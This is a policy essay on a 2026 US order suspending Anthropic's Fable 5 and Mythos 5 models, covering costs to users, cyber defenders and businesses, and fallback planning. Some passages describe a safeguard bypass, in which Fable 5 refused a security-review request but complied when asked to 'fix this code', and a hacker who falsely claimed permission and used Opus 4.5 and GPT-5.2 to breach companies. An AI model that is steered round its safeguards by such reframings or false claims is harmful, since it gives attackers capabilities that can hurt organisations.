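If Anthropic had already verified every user's nationality, it could have kept most Americans connected in June. But everyone would have had to link an identity document, and perhaps a scan of their face, to an account where they might discuss an illness or a violent partner. Some would reasonably have stopped using the model.

Even limited checks have drawn complaints. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that from 8 July, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to request an identity document, a selfie and a template of the user's facial geometry. A spokesperson said the checks applied to a small number of flagged accounts and would let their owners appeal. Critics objected to data retention by Persona, the identity-verification company, and to Peter Thiel's investment in it. Anthropic says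 Persona stores the images and Anthropic does not use them to train its models, though Persona may use the data to improve its fraud prevention.

Users have also reported losing access after submitting their identity documents. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa who said Anthropic suspended the account immediately after the check, two days after taking a subscription payment. Anthropic offers Claude in New Zealand, and its published rules do not bar Russians. Some people with Chinese passports said they kept their accounts, while another reported passing a check on 31 October and losing access after a second on 12 November.

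These reports don't establish that nationality was the reason for the closures. The users may have broken another rule, such as the ban on opening an account from an unsupported country, and Anthropic has not said how many accounts it has closed. But if a developer does start treating a passport as evidence of where someone lives, emigrants will be the first to be wrongly cut off.

Companies would also be affected, since an employer that had to keep foreign staff away from a model would need to split teams or stop using the model in shared tools. Many would find it simpler to leave foreigners off a project. The letter of 26 June avoided this by exempting foreign employees.

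Cutting off only some users also reduces the political pressure to end a recall. In June, American businesses and security experts lost the models along with everyone else, and many of them lobbied to get them back. If only foreigners had lost access, the order would have done less harm, but fewer people with influence in Washington would have objected, and it might have lasted longer. Sorting users more accurately makes a recall less damaging and therefore easier to order, which is welcome when the danger is real but is a poor reason to collect a passport from every chatbot user.

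### What developers have built since

Developers have mostly improved their checks of users' location and organisation. Since 12 November, Anthropic has applied an updated policy that bars people and businesses in unsupported countries, and companies elsewhere that are controlled by owners in those countries. EconoTimes reports that signs of access from such a country, or of unauthorised reselling, can lead to an identity check. Google introduced its labels for resellers' end users on 11 November.

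OpenAI used an approved list to launch GPT-5.6, releasing it on 26 June first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Starting with a short list is less disruptive than removing users later, because the people left off do not yet depend on the model, though they still have to wait for it.

Anthropic planned to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). But in the letter lifting the controls, Lutnick kept the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

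If he used that right, Anthropic could probably keep vetted organisations connected, provided the government accepted a list of them from the first day. The company does not appear to have built a nationality check for every user, so an order worded like the one in June would probably still cut the whole public off from Fable 5.

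## What cyber defenders lose

Cyber defenders were among the first users to regain access to Mythos 5 in June. Some of them had led the public campaign against the order, arguing that it hurt defenders more than attackers. That was probably true of Mythos 5, which few attackers can have had. The argument is much less convincing for Fable 5, which already sent many security questions to an older model.

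### How defenders use these models

Defenders want to find flaws before attackers do. They can give a model a program's source code and ask it to look for mistakes, such as a place where the program writes more data than its memory has room for. The model may report dozens of candidates, and somebody has to work out which are real and which matter. It helps if the model can also write an exploit, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks reported that Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, could chain several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix first.

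The defender then writes a patch and checks that it fixes the vulnerability without breaking anything else. A model can help with both steps. Defenders also use models to analyse malware and write detection rules, which monitoring software uses to recognise attacks, as The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* explains.

Attackers can use many of the same abilities as defenders, sometimes with the same prompt. The Next Web reports that Fable 5 refused when Amazon's researchers first asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they then asked it to "fix this code". Programmers routinely make the second request. Katie Moussouris, the outside expert who read Amazon's report, wrote that any change to prevent this would make the model less useful to defenders, according to Axios.

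### What Project Glasswing found

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners in April 2026. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (rated high or critical), according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The model also helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

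Some of this is probably due to funding rather than the model. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for that much searching. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was unclear. The model's main benefits to defenders were probably fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws were serious.

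The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had checked their code with other AI tools before they received five reports from Mythos Preview. Only one described a real vulnerability, and it was minor. The security expert Bruce Schneier writes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models.

Fixing the flaws has gone much more slowly. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers. By 22 May it had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

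*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that nearly five months into the project, the total had reached 26,153 findings, and Anthropic's public ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, also found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

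Companies can repair their own code faster because they don't have to wait for volunteers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws. They did it with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that the June order did not affect.

### What Glasswing members had left in June

By June, about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Glasswing (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). They had used Mythos 5 for at most three days when Anthropic switched it off. None could use it for the next two weeks, and firms not on the government's approved list waited longer.

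Defenders still had other tools. Opus 4.8 remained available, and since May Anthropic had offered qualifying security teams scanning software to use with public models, which it and its partners had originally built around Mythos Preview. Anthropic also let verified professionals use its models without some of the cyber safeguards.

It is less clear whether Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview, though it seems likelier that they did. Anthropic said on 12 June that the order would not affect access to "all other Anthropic models", which would include Mythos Preview, and the Commerce letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* said both Mythos models had been available only to Glasswing members "before Friday", which could mean that members lost Mythos Preview too.

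How much members lost depends heavily on the answer. In CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. A member who went back to Mythos Preview would have lost about a fifth of Mythos 5's success rate, and one who went back to Opus 4.8 would have lost more than half. The loss was probably smaller for finding flaws, which older models already did well.

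### The open letter

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who is now chief product officer at Corridor, organised an open letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. It came out on Sunday 14 June. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, and about 100 by Monday. SC Media counted 126 signatures that week, and Axios put the number at nearly 150.

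Turner quotes the letter in *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders*. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good". They argued that any model has to recognise insecure code to write secure code, so Amazon had not found an offensive ability. They warned that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind and that the Chinese government probably had better, unpublished ones. In their view, the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

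They did not all oppose regulation. They asked for rules that are based on scientific evaluation and a democratic process, give companies time to fix a problem, and restrict no more than public safety requires.

The 126 signatories knew the subject well, and many had a commercial interest in it. They included at least 26 current and former heads of security and 21 chief executives. Several ran firms that sell security products, such as Sophos and Socket. Others worked for Google and Nvidia, which were Glasswing members, though the letter listed employers for reference only. Academics such as Schneier and Eugene Spafford had less obvious reasons to favour Anthropic. VulnCheck's chief executive also signed, and his company later published Garrity's unflattering count of Glasswing's results.

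Critics of the letter include Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, who said its statements "contradict each other", SC Media reported. Defenders lose little if other models are about as good as Mythos, but if losing it is dangerous, Mythos must do something the others can't, which is what worried officials. The signatories can't fully argue both points, but they can still argue that Amazon had found an ordinary ability and that the government withdrew an unusually good tool because of it.

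### Each side's next-best tool

After a recall, defenders and attackers both turn to the best tool they still have. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared several possible replacements on ExploitBench, which gives a model real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measures how far it gets towards a full exploit.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Who could use it in mid-June |
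|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57% | Glasswing members, if it stayed on |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | The public, with safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 | 38% | The public, with safeguards |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21% | Anyone with enough hardware, from 16 June |

Judging by the scores, defenders had better fallback models than attackers who relied on open weights. But CAISI tested the American models with their outer safeguards off, and most defenders have to use them with the safeguards on. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks, and anyone running their own copy can remove its safeguards. So if Opus 4.8 blocks a law-abiding defender's request, that defender may get less help than a criminal with a weaker model.

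Criminals can also use the stronger models by lying to them. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he had permission to test the companies' systems, and they flagged his requests ten times in more than 1,000 sessions.

Uren concludes that governments can't keep such tools from attackers and should focus on improving security. That argument is convincing for routine break-ins, which no longer require the best model. But a foreign intelligence service with skilled staff and well-defended targets might still benefit from Mythos 5. Epoch AI examined the break-in at Hugging Face that summer and noted that open-weight models had not yet reached that level.

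### How long the lead lasts

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October study for Epoch AI, Lee and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on their index of cyber tests, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

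AISI treats this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download similar abilities. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made the same point in August, writing of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" (quoted in Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*).

With Mythos 5, defenders had a head start of about five months. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three simulated networks. A Glasswing member on the approved list lost at most two weeks, or about a tenth of its head start, and less if it still had Mythos Preview. If the suspension had lasted until November, the member would have lost nearly all of it.

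Even a tenth may be too high, because many defenders were no longer limited by how fast they could find flaws. On 22 May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it had not yet reported to maintainers. Volunteers who already have more reports than they can handle lose little if no new ones arrive for two weeks. A company with plenty of engineers and no backlog would have lost more, as would a team halfway through testing a patch.

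### Hours to attack, weeks to patch

The government's best argument is that attacks can happen much faster than repairs. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can then attack machines that haven't installed it. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Anthropic's own researchers (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models speed this up. They gave Mythos Preview 18 security fixes for Firefox and 21 for the core of Windows, and it produced eight working exploits from each set. The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and the Windows ones cost about $2,000 each.

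Users get the fixes much more slowly. The Firefox fixes were public for a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. Microsoft's automatic patching service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of devices, and it does not force a restart until day 11.

Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. In June 2026 that was the 9th, the day Fable 5 launched. If Amazon's bypass had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5, a foreign intelligence service could have opened an account that day and had working exploits before many organisations installed the updates. It could also have left backdoors in the machines it reached, which neither the patch nor a later recall would remove. Three days of access might do more harm than defenders could repair in months, and preventing that would be worth two weeks without a useful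 tool.

The published evidence suggests a much smaller flaw. Opus 4.8 could match what Amazon got from Fable 5, yet in experiments by Xiao and colleagues it produced only two Firefox exploits and no complete Windows exploit. That result also complicates the signatories' argument. If Opus 4.8 fell so far short of Mythos-class models, those models were unusually good at weaponising flaws, and officials had good reason to worry about any bypass that might unlock them.

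### Why the two models need separate answers

Defenders using Fable 5 lost little help with security work. The model's classifiers already sent most requests to find vulnerabilities to Opus 4.8, which stayed available. Stamos himself told Axios that nobody could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and ask for all the security bugs. Defenders did lose help with everything the classifiers let through, such as writing safer code and fixing ordinary mistakes, which was a real loss but one shared by programmers in every field.

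Attackers could open Fable 5 accounts like anyone else. If the bypass was as bad as officials feared, suspending Fable 5 hurt attackers far more than defenders. If the bypass was minor, neither side lost much that mattered for security.

The defenders' complaint is much stronger for Mythos 5. Only vetted organisations had it, so switching it off deprived attackers of it only if someone had stolen or leaked access. Officials reportedly suspected that a China-linked group had such access, but Anthropic could have cut off a suspect account without disconnecting the other members. Few defenders were affected, though. Korman pointed out that Glasswing's exclusivity would keep Mythos from most defenders even if the government lifted the order.

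Some losses may outlast the suspension. Fable 5's stricter new filter also hinders people trying to repair their own code. Stamos told Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". If developers respond by removing abilities that a regulator might dislike, defenders will have worse tools even without a recall.

### Measuring the damage

The number of patches that the suspension delayed would measure the harm much better than the number of signatures, but it can't be worked out from Anthropic's ledger. Garrity notes that the company has updated the ledger in only two large batches, and that its dates don't show when each finding was added, so a slowdown in June would not be visible. Glasswing members could publish how many scans they stopped, how many repairs were delayed, and whether anyone attacked the unrepaired flaws in the meantime.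 Officials could say whether anybody used the bypass in an attack before 12 June.

Some people called October's wave of critical vulnerabilities, which included one in GitLab, "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) took the wave as a sign that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. Nothing connects it to the weeks that defenders lost in June. Lambert thought that the strain on emergency teams looked like "the system working", and more disclosures can also mean that defenders are finding more flaws.

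By then, attackers could download models with some of the ability that had alarmed the government. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM 5.3 to turn Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Recalling Mythos 5 in December would take it away from defenders, but attackers would still have Kimi K3.1 Pro.

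Recalling a newer model would involve a different trade-off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, had broken into a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to breach. If open-weight models need another four to seven months to match these two, withdrawing either one now could still keep a powerful tool from attackers, but it would also deprive defenders of most of the time they have to prepare.

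## What businesses lose, and how they can prepare

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. It lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, as did everyone else, and sued the US government on 23 June. Its lawsuit is an example of the losses a business may claim after a recall. Economists have measured such losses more carefully, mostly in shorter or milder interruptions.

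### Legion's case against the government

Legion's platform depended on Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Some of Legion's programmers were Canadians working from Canada, so the order would have barred them even if Anthropic had found a way to keep the models available to Americans.

Legion had access to Fable 5 for only three days. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that the company was still integrating it into its products when the model went offline. Even so, Legion said in its complaint that it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously", as quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued that AI advances too fast for a company to catch up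 later.

The word "existential" is hard to accept, because Legion must have been running its platform on something else the week before, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Its rivals also lost Fable 5 that night, though any that had built on another developer's models could carry on. The law probably influenced the wording, since an American court will normally grant a preliminary injunction only to prevent harm that money can't put right later. It is much easier to believe that Legion had planned its development around the new model and had to stop.

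Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under export and sanctions law and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. The claim under that Act faced a serious obstacle because Congress exempted most export control decisions from it. Legion asked the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement in the meantime. It did not sue Anthropic, which it said had only obeyed the order.

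The court never ruled on these claims. Legion dropped the suit after Fable 5 became available again, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. The firm quotes Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying that every company building on American AI still "faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption".

### Programmers during Italy's ChatGPT block

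Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT in April 2023 came without warning and applied to the whole country at once, so researchers could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere.

The first study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), compared more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of the block, Italian programmers who belonged to an organisation were about half as likely as usual to release a new version of their software, but they then returned to normal. Searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, both rose, and the researchers suspected that people had spent part of those two days finding a way around the block.

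Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which added Spain to the comparison. It covered more than 36,000 users over the four working days before the block and the four after it began. They found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, so the earlier 50% figure is not a reliable estimate of how the block affected programmers' productivity. People with newer GitHub accounts, whom they treated as less experienced, did more without ChatGPT. The clearest loss was in closing "issues", which are reported bugs and requests. Italians became roughly a third less likely to close one on a given day.

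Four working days is too short a period to judge the loss over a month. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy blocked ChatGPT to four weeks after. Losing ChatGPT reduced Italian developers' productivity by 6.4%, measured by the projects they started, the code they contributed and the changes they proposed. Their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4% as a result of the block. When ChatGPT returned, they did 9.6% more of the reviewing and discussion through which programmers learn from each other.

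In this longer study, inexperienced developers gained the most productivity from ChatGPT, whereas the four-day comparison suggests the opposite. Perhaps beginners without a chatbot write more code in the first few days and then get stuck more often. The two teams also measured output differently, so this explanation is only a guess.

Both studies may understate the effect of losing a model completely. They count people who got around the block as having lost ChatGPT, which dilutes the measured effect, although Bonabi and colleagues tested for this and thought it made little difference. GitHub's Copilot, which used OpenAI's technology, also kept working in Italy. The better estimate for the four-week block is a loss of about 6%, which most businesses could survive.

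### Share prices and a fear of the next block

Investors seem to have reacted much more strongly. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, sorted listed Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist with, and compared them with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The more exposed Italian companies lost about 9% of their value during the block relative to the less exposed ones. Smaller and newer companies lost more. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

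Lost output can't explain a fall of that size. A company worth fifteen times its yearly profit would lose only about half a percent of its value if it lost an entire month's profit. If the 9% figure is right, most of it must reflect worries about the future, such as further blocks or stricter rules. Share prices did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits that explanation. If so, a government that restores a model quickly but doesn't say when it might act again leaves much of the damage in place.

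The figure comes from a working paper, and the abstract of the published journal version doesn't mention it. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the financial analysts who forecast companies' earnings. During the block, analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between buying and selling prices for shares also widened, which made trading more expensive for investors, including some who may never have used ChatGPT.

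### What stops during an outage

A model also becomes unavailable when its host has a technical fault, and this happens far more often than recalls do. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and computing providers between January 2025 and October 2026. Anthropic had 303 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between an hour and a day, adding up to 838 hours. OpenAI had 175, adding up to 887 hours. (Many faults are partial, so the models were not completely unavailable for all of that time.)

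Wu then looked at people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Ethereum records both when someone releases a new program and when an existing program makes a trade, so Wu could measure software development separately from the trading itself. On the day of an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell by a third. It was also down by a third two days later, probably because the outage had delayed code at an earlier stage. Releases seemed to pick up three days after the outage, but over the four days they were about 15% below normal.

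Programs already running kept up their usual rate of arbitrage trades, which exploit price differences between exchanges. These programs have to react in a fraction of a second, so they don't wait for a language model's answer. In a short recall, a company that uses a model only to write software can likewise expect its current product to keep working and its next version to be late. If the product itself sends requests to the model, as Legion's did, customers can lose the service immediately.

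Ordinary investors use chatbots too. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that share trading fell when ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just been in the news. Volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major outages between February and August 2023, according to SMU, the Singapore university where Cheng teaches. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* found that trading volume among small investors fell by 5.6% during outages. Less trading costs brokers commission, but it doesn't necessarily hurt investors, because some of the missing trades may have been bad ones.

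### Why the losses may be larger now

In 2023 most people used ChatGPT by typing a question and deciding what to do with the answer. When they lost access to it, they still knew how to do their jobs, because they had been doing them without ChatGPT six months earlier. Agents now carry out whole tasks, sometimes overnight and unsupervised. A company that loses an agent loses the work as well as the advice, and the employees who used to do that work may have left or moved to other jobs.

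Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), which found that customer support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept most of their extra speed when it went down, apparently because they had learnt from it. But these staff were still handling the conversations themselves. If a support department hands its conversations to an agent, nobody there learns from it.

A recall also lasts longer than an outage, and nobody knows in advance how much longer. If a model is down for an afternoon, staff can catch up the next day, but eighteen days of customer requests are harder to clear, and some customers won't wait.

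On the other hand, businesses have many more models to choose from than Italians had in 2023. The June recall left Opus 4.8 available, which could do most of what Fable 5 did. A company's loss depends more on how quickly it can switch models than on how good its preferred model was. So the 2023 studies probably understate the loss for a company whose agents stop altogether, but they may overstate it for one that can move to a nearly equal model the same day.

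### Why a good substitute still costs money

Suppose a company uses a model to read contracts and flag risky clauses. It has added to its instructions over months of trial and error, partly to counter the old model's tendencies. A replacement may follow those corrections too literally. The company's software also requires answers in a particular format, and one misplaced bracket can make it reject a correct answer.

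A new model can also cause subtler trouble by scoring the same contracts differently. If the company sends every contract with a risk score above seven to a lawyer, a model that gives slightly higher scores might double the lawyers' work. One that gives lower scores might let bad contracts through for months before anyone noticed. To find out which is happening, the company needs to run the new model on old contracts with known right answers and have somebody check its mistakes.

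Getting a replacement model approved can take longer than the engineering, and hiring more programmers doesn't speed up the approval. A bank's risk department, for example, may have approved only one model for one purpose, and the bank's contracts with customers may require notice before another supplier handles their data.

Then the old model comes back, and the company has to decide whether to switch again. If it needed two weeks to adapt to a substitute and started on the evening of 12 June, it would have finished about five days before Fable 5 returned. In hindsight, waiting would have been cheaper. But if the suspension had lasted until autumn, waiting could have ruined the business. A company that has adapted to a substitute beforehand doesn't have to guess how long a suspension will last.

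### Choosing a fallback

The cheapest useful preparation is one fallback model that the company has tested. The company writes instructions for the fallback, runs both models on the same set of old cases, and repeats the test whenever either model or the product changes. It should also send a small share of real work to the fallback, because test cases tend to be tidier than real ones. The cost is mostly staff time, and it recurs every year. After the June order, Baker McKenzie advised companies to consider building redundancy across several models, but warned that this could be "costly and inefficient".

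The right fallback depends on what might fail. Opus 4.8 was a good one in June, but it would not help if a fault or an order stopped Anthropic's whole service. A model from another developer covers that case, but the business using it must then carry out two security reviews and manage two contracts, and it may lose a bulk discount. It may also have to avoid features that only one of the models offers.

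Choosing a second American developer doesn't remove the political risk, because the same government can restrict both suppliers. DW reported that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 that June to a short list of partners after a request to restrict access, though this affected a new model and not one already in use.

A company's best protection against its supplier being ordered to stop service is an open-weight model on its own machines. Storing the file costs little, but the hardware to run a large model would sit idle most of the time. The company can plan to rent hardware when needed, but in a large recall many others would want to do the same. For most companies, a smaller open model that handles only essential work is a better reserve than a full copy of the normal service. For example, a company that checks contracts might use the smaller model for urgent ones and let the rest wait.

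Baker McKenzie also recommended listing the staff who could lawfully keep using a model. Making the list takes very little work, and it would let a company ask for its access back sooner if an order exempted some users.

### Notice, contracts and insurance

Developers can promise notice before they retire a model, and two or three months is enough for many customers to switch to another one, but no developer can promise notice of an emergency order that takes effect at once. A customer can still ask the developer to pass on any warning it can legally give, and to tell customers as soon as an order arrives. This takes the developer almost no effort and might give an engineer time to stop an agent safely.

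Contracts usually let a developer suspend a service to comply with the law, and they usually cap the developer's liability. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms. The most valuable are probably a refund for prepaid service it can't use, and the right to leave a long commitment if a suspension lasts more than, say, two weeks. A guaranteed price on a substitute would also help. The developer will want something in return, such as a higher price or a longer commitment, and a small company like Legion may have to accept the standard terms.

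The company should also check what it has promised its own customers. If it has sold them "analysis by Fable 5", a recall puts it in breach even when another model does the job well. It is safer to promise a standard of accuracy and keep the right to change the model after giving prompt notice. Some customers will reasonably want a say in the change, especially if their data would go to a new supplier.

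Cyber insurance may not cover losses from a recall. Many policies cover income lost when a supplier's computers fail, often after a waiting period of several hours. But the cover commonly depends on an attack or a technical failure, and policies often exclude losses from government orders. On 12 June Anthropic's computers were working normally, so these policies might not have covered its customers' losses. A company that wants cover for a recall can ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers a government order against a supplier. Insurers may charge heavily for this or refuse, because one order could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day.

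### Exit plans at European banks

Banks and insurers in the European Union must prepare for losing an important technology supplier under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554), which has applied since January 2025. For each technology service that supports a critical or important function, they need a documented and tested plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting their business. They must identify alternatives and work out how to move their data to another supplier or bring the work in-house. DORA applies to technology services in general, which would very likely include a hosted AI model, such as one a bank uses to detect fraud.

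These rules don't fully suit hosted models. A bank can take its customer records to another supplier, but it can't take the model, and the bank's instructions and tests may be much less useful with a different one. DORA also requires contracts for important services to include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. This helps in a dispute between the bank and the supplier, but not when a government has forbidden the supplier to continue.

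The duty to test the plan is therefore the most valuable part for recalls. A bank could switch off its main model for an hour on a quiet day and see whether fraud checks still work. Testing takes staff time and risks some disruption, but it will expose a forgotten dependency that a written plan would miss. Companies outside finance would benefit from running the same test, though most don't need the paperwork.

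### A company with and without a fallback

*All the numbers in this example are invented.* A company checks 2,000 contracts each working day and charges $20 for each. It pays $2 per contract to use an AI model. A recall makes the model unavailable for twelve working days, about as long as Fable 5 was off.

Without a fallback, the company can't check any contracts for four days while its engineers switch to another model. It loses $160,000 in sales but saves $16,000 in model fees. The emergency work costs $30,000. For the other eight days, the hastily adapted model makes mistakes, and lawyers have to recheck 10% of contracts at $30 each.

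With a tested fallback from another developer, which costs the same to use, work continues on the first day. The fallback still isn't quite as good, so lawyers recheck 4% of contracts for all twelve days. Keeping it ready costs $50,000 a year.

| Invented costs | No fallback | Tested fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales, minus saved model fees | $144,000 | $0 |
| Extra checks by lawyers | $48,000 | $28,800 |
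| Emergency engineering | $30,000 | $0 |
| **Loss from the recall** | **$222,000** | **$28,800** |
| Yearly cost of preparation | $0 | $50,000 |

The fallback saves $193,200 in a recall. It costs $50,000 a year, so it pays for itself only if such recalls happen more than about once every four years, which a manager might reasonably doubt.

A fallback can also save money during ordinary outages. Suppose the main model fails ten times a year, for half a working day each time. Without a fallback, two-thirds of the waiting customers come back later and a third go elsewhere, which costs the company $60,000 a year. With a fallback, the company loses no sales and pays $12,000 a year for extra checks. The $48,000 saved covers most of the $50,000 annual cost of preparation, so protection against a recall costs a net $2,000 a year.

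The table leaves out what may be the largest loss, which is customers who leave during the recall and don't come back. If 5% do, the company loses about $450,000 over the following year, twice as much as everything else combined. It would probably lose fewer customers if its competitors had lost the same model and were just as unprepared.

### Who should pay for a mistaken recall?

American law gives a customer little chance of compensation from the government. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts cancel unlawful decisions but does not provide for damages. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, but *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) suggests that customers are unlikely to qualify. In that case, a company had a contract to buy steel at a good price when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War.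 The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract without taking it, and owed the company nothing. Legion's contract with Anthropic was in much the same position.

There is a good argument for changing this. Officials who order a recall would have more reason to check the evidence or choose a narrower measure if their department had to pay for the losses. Governments sometimes pay for harm done in an emergency. The United States compensates farmers for poultry it orders destroyed to control bird flu. In 2011, after German officials wrongly blamed Spanish cucumbers for a deadly E. coli outbreak, the EU made more than €200 million available to vegetable growers.

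The main argument against compensation is that officials could hesitate to recall a dangerous model for fear of the bill. They may have to act on a report that is reasonable at the time but turns out to be wrong. If hundreds of millions of people use the model, even small payments would add up to a huge sum. Full compensation would also reward companies that hadn't prepared, because those with a good fallback would lose less and so receive less.

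A limited scheme could avoid most of these problems. The developer should refund customers for service they couldn't use, whoever was at fault. Customers should bear their other losses for the first few days, which gives them a reason to keep a fallback. After that, the government should pay documented costs if an independent reviewer finds that the evidence officials had didn't justify the order, or that they kept it in force after learning it was unnecessary. It should not pay for an honest mistake based on good evidence. If the developer caused the recall by hiding a fault or refusing to fix it, the developer should pay instead.

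The scheme should not cover lost profits, because every company would claim that it had been about to succeed. Under these rules, if a reviewer had found the June order unjustified, Legion could have claimed for work it had to redo after the first few days, but not for the ground it said it had lost to competitors, which nobody could reliably measure.

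## Governments that depend on a model they do not control

Governments use hosted models too, sometimes for urgent work such as searching a power grid's software for flaws. In June 2026 the US government cut allied governments off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three months earlier, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a security risk, partly because officials feared the company would cut American forces off from its models.

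### Allies cut off by Washington

The order made no exception for allies, although the Trump administration said it feared intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Just Security reports that many allied governments already relied on Mythos for security work. Mythos 5 was only three days old, so they lost little at first if Anthropic kept Mythos Preview running, as it probably did. But they had learnt that Washington could cut them off without warning.

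Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the order "baffling" because the same officials had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China. G7 leaders were meeting in France that week, and several of their governments were already trying to rely less on American technology.

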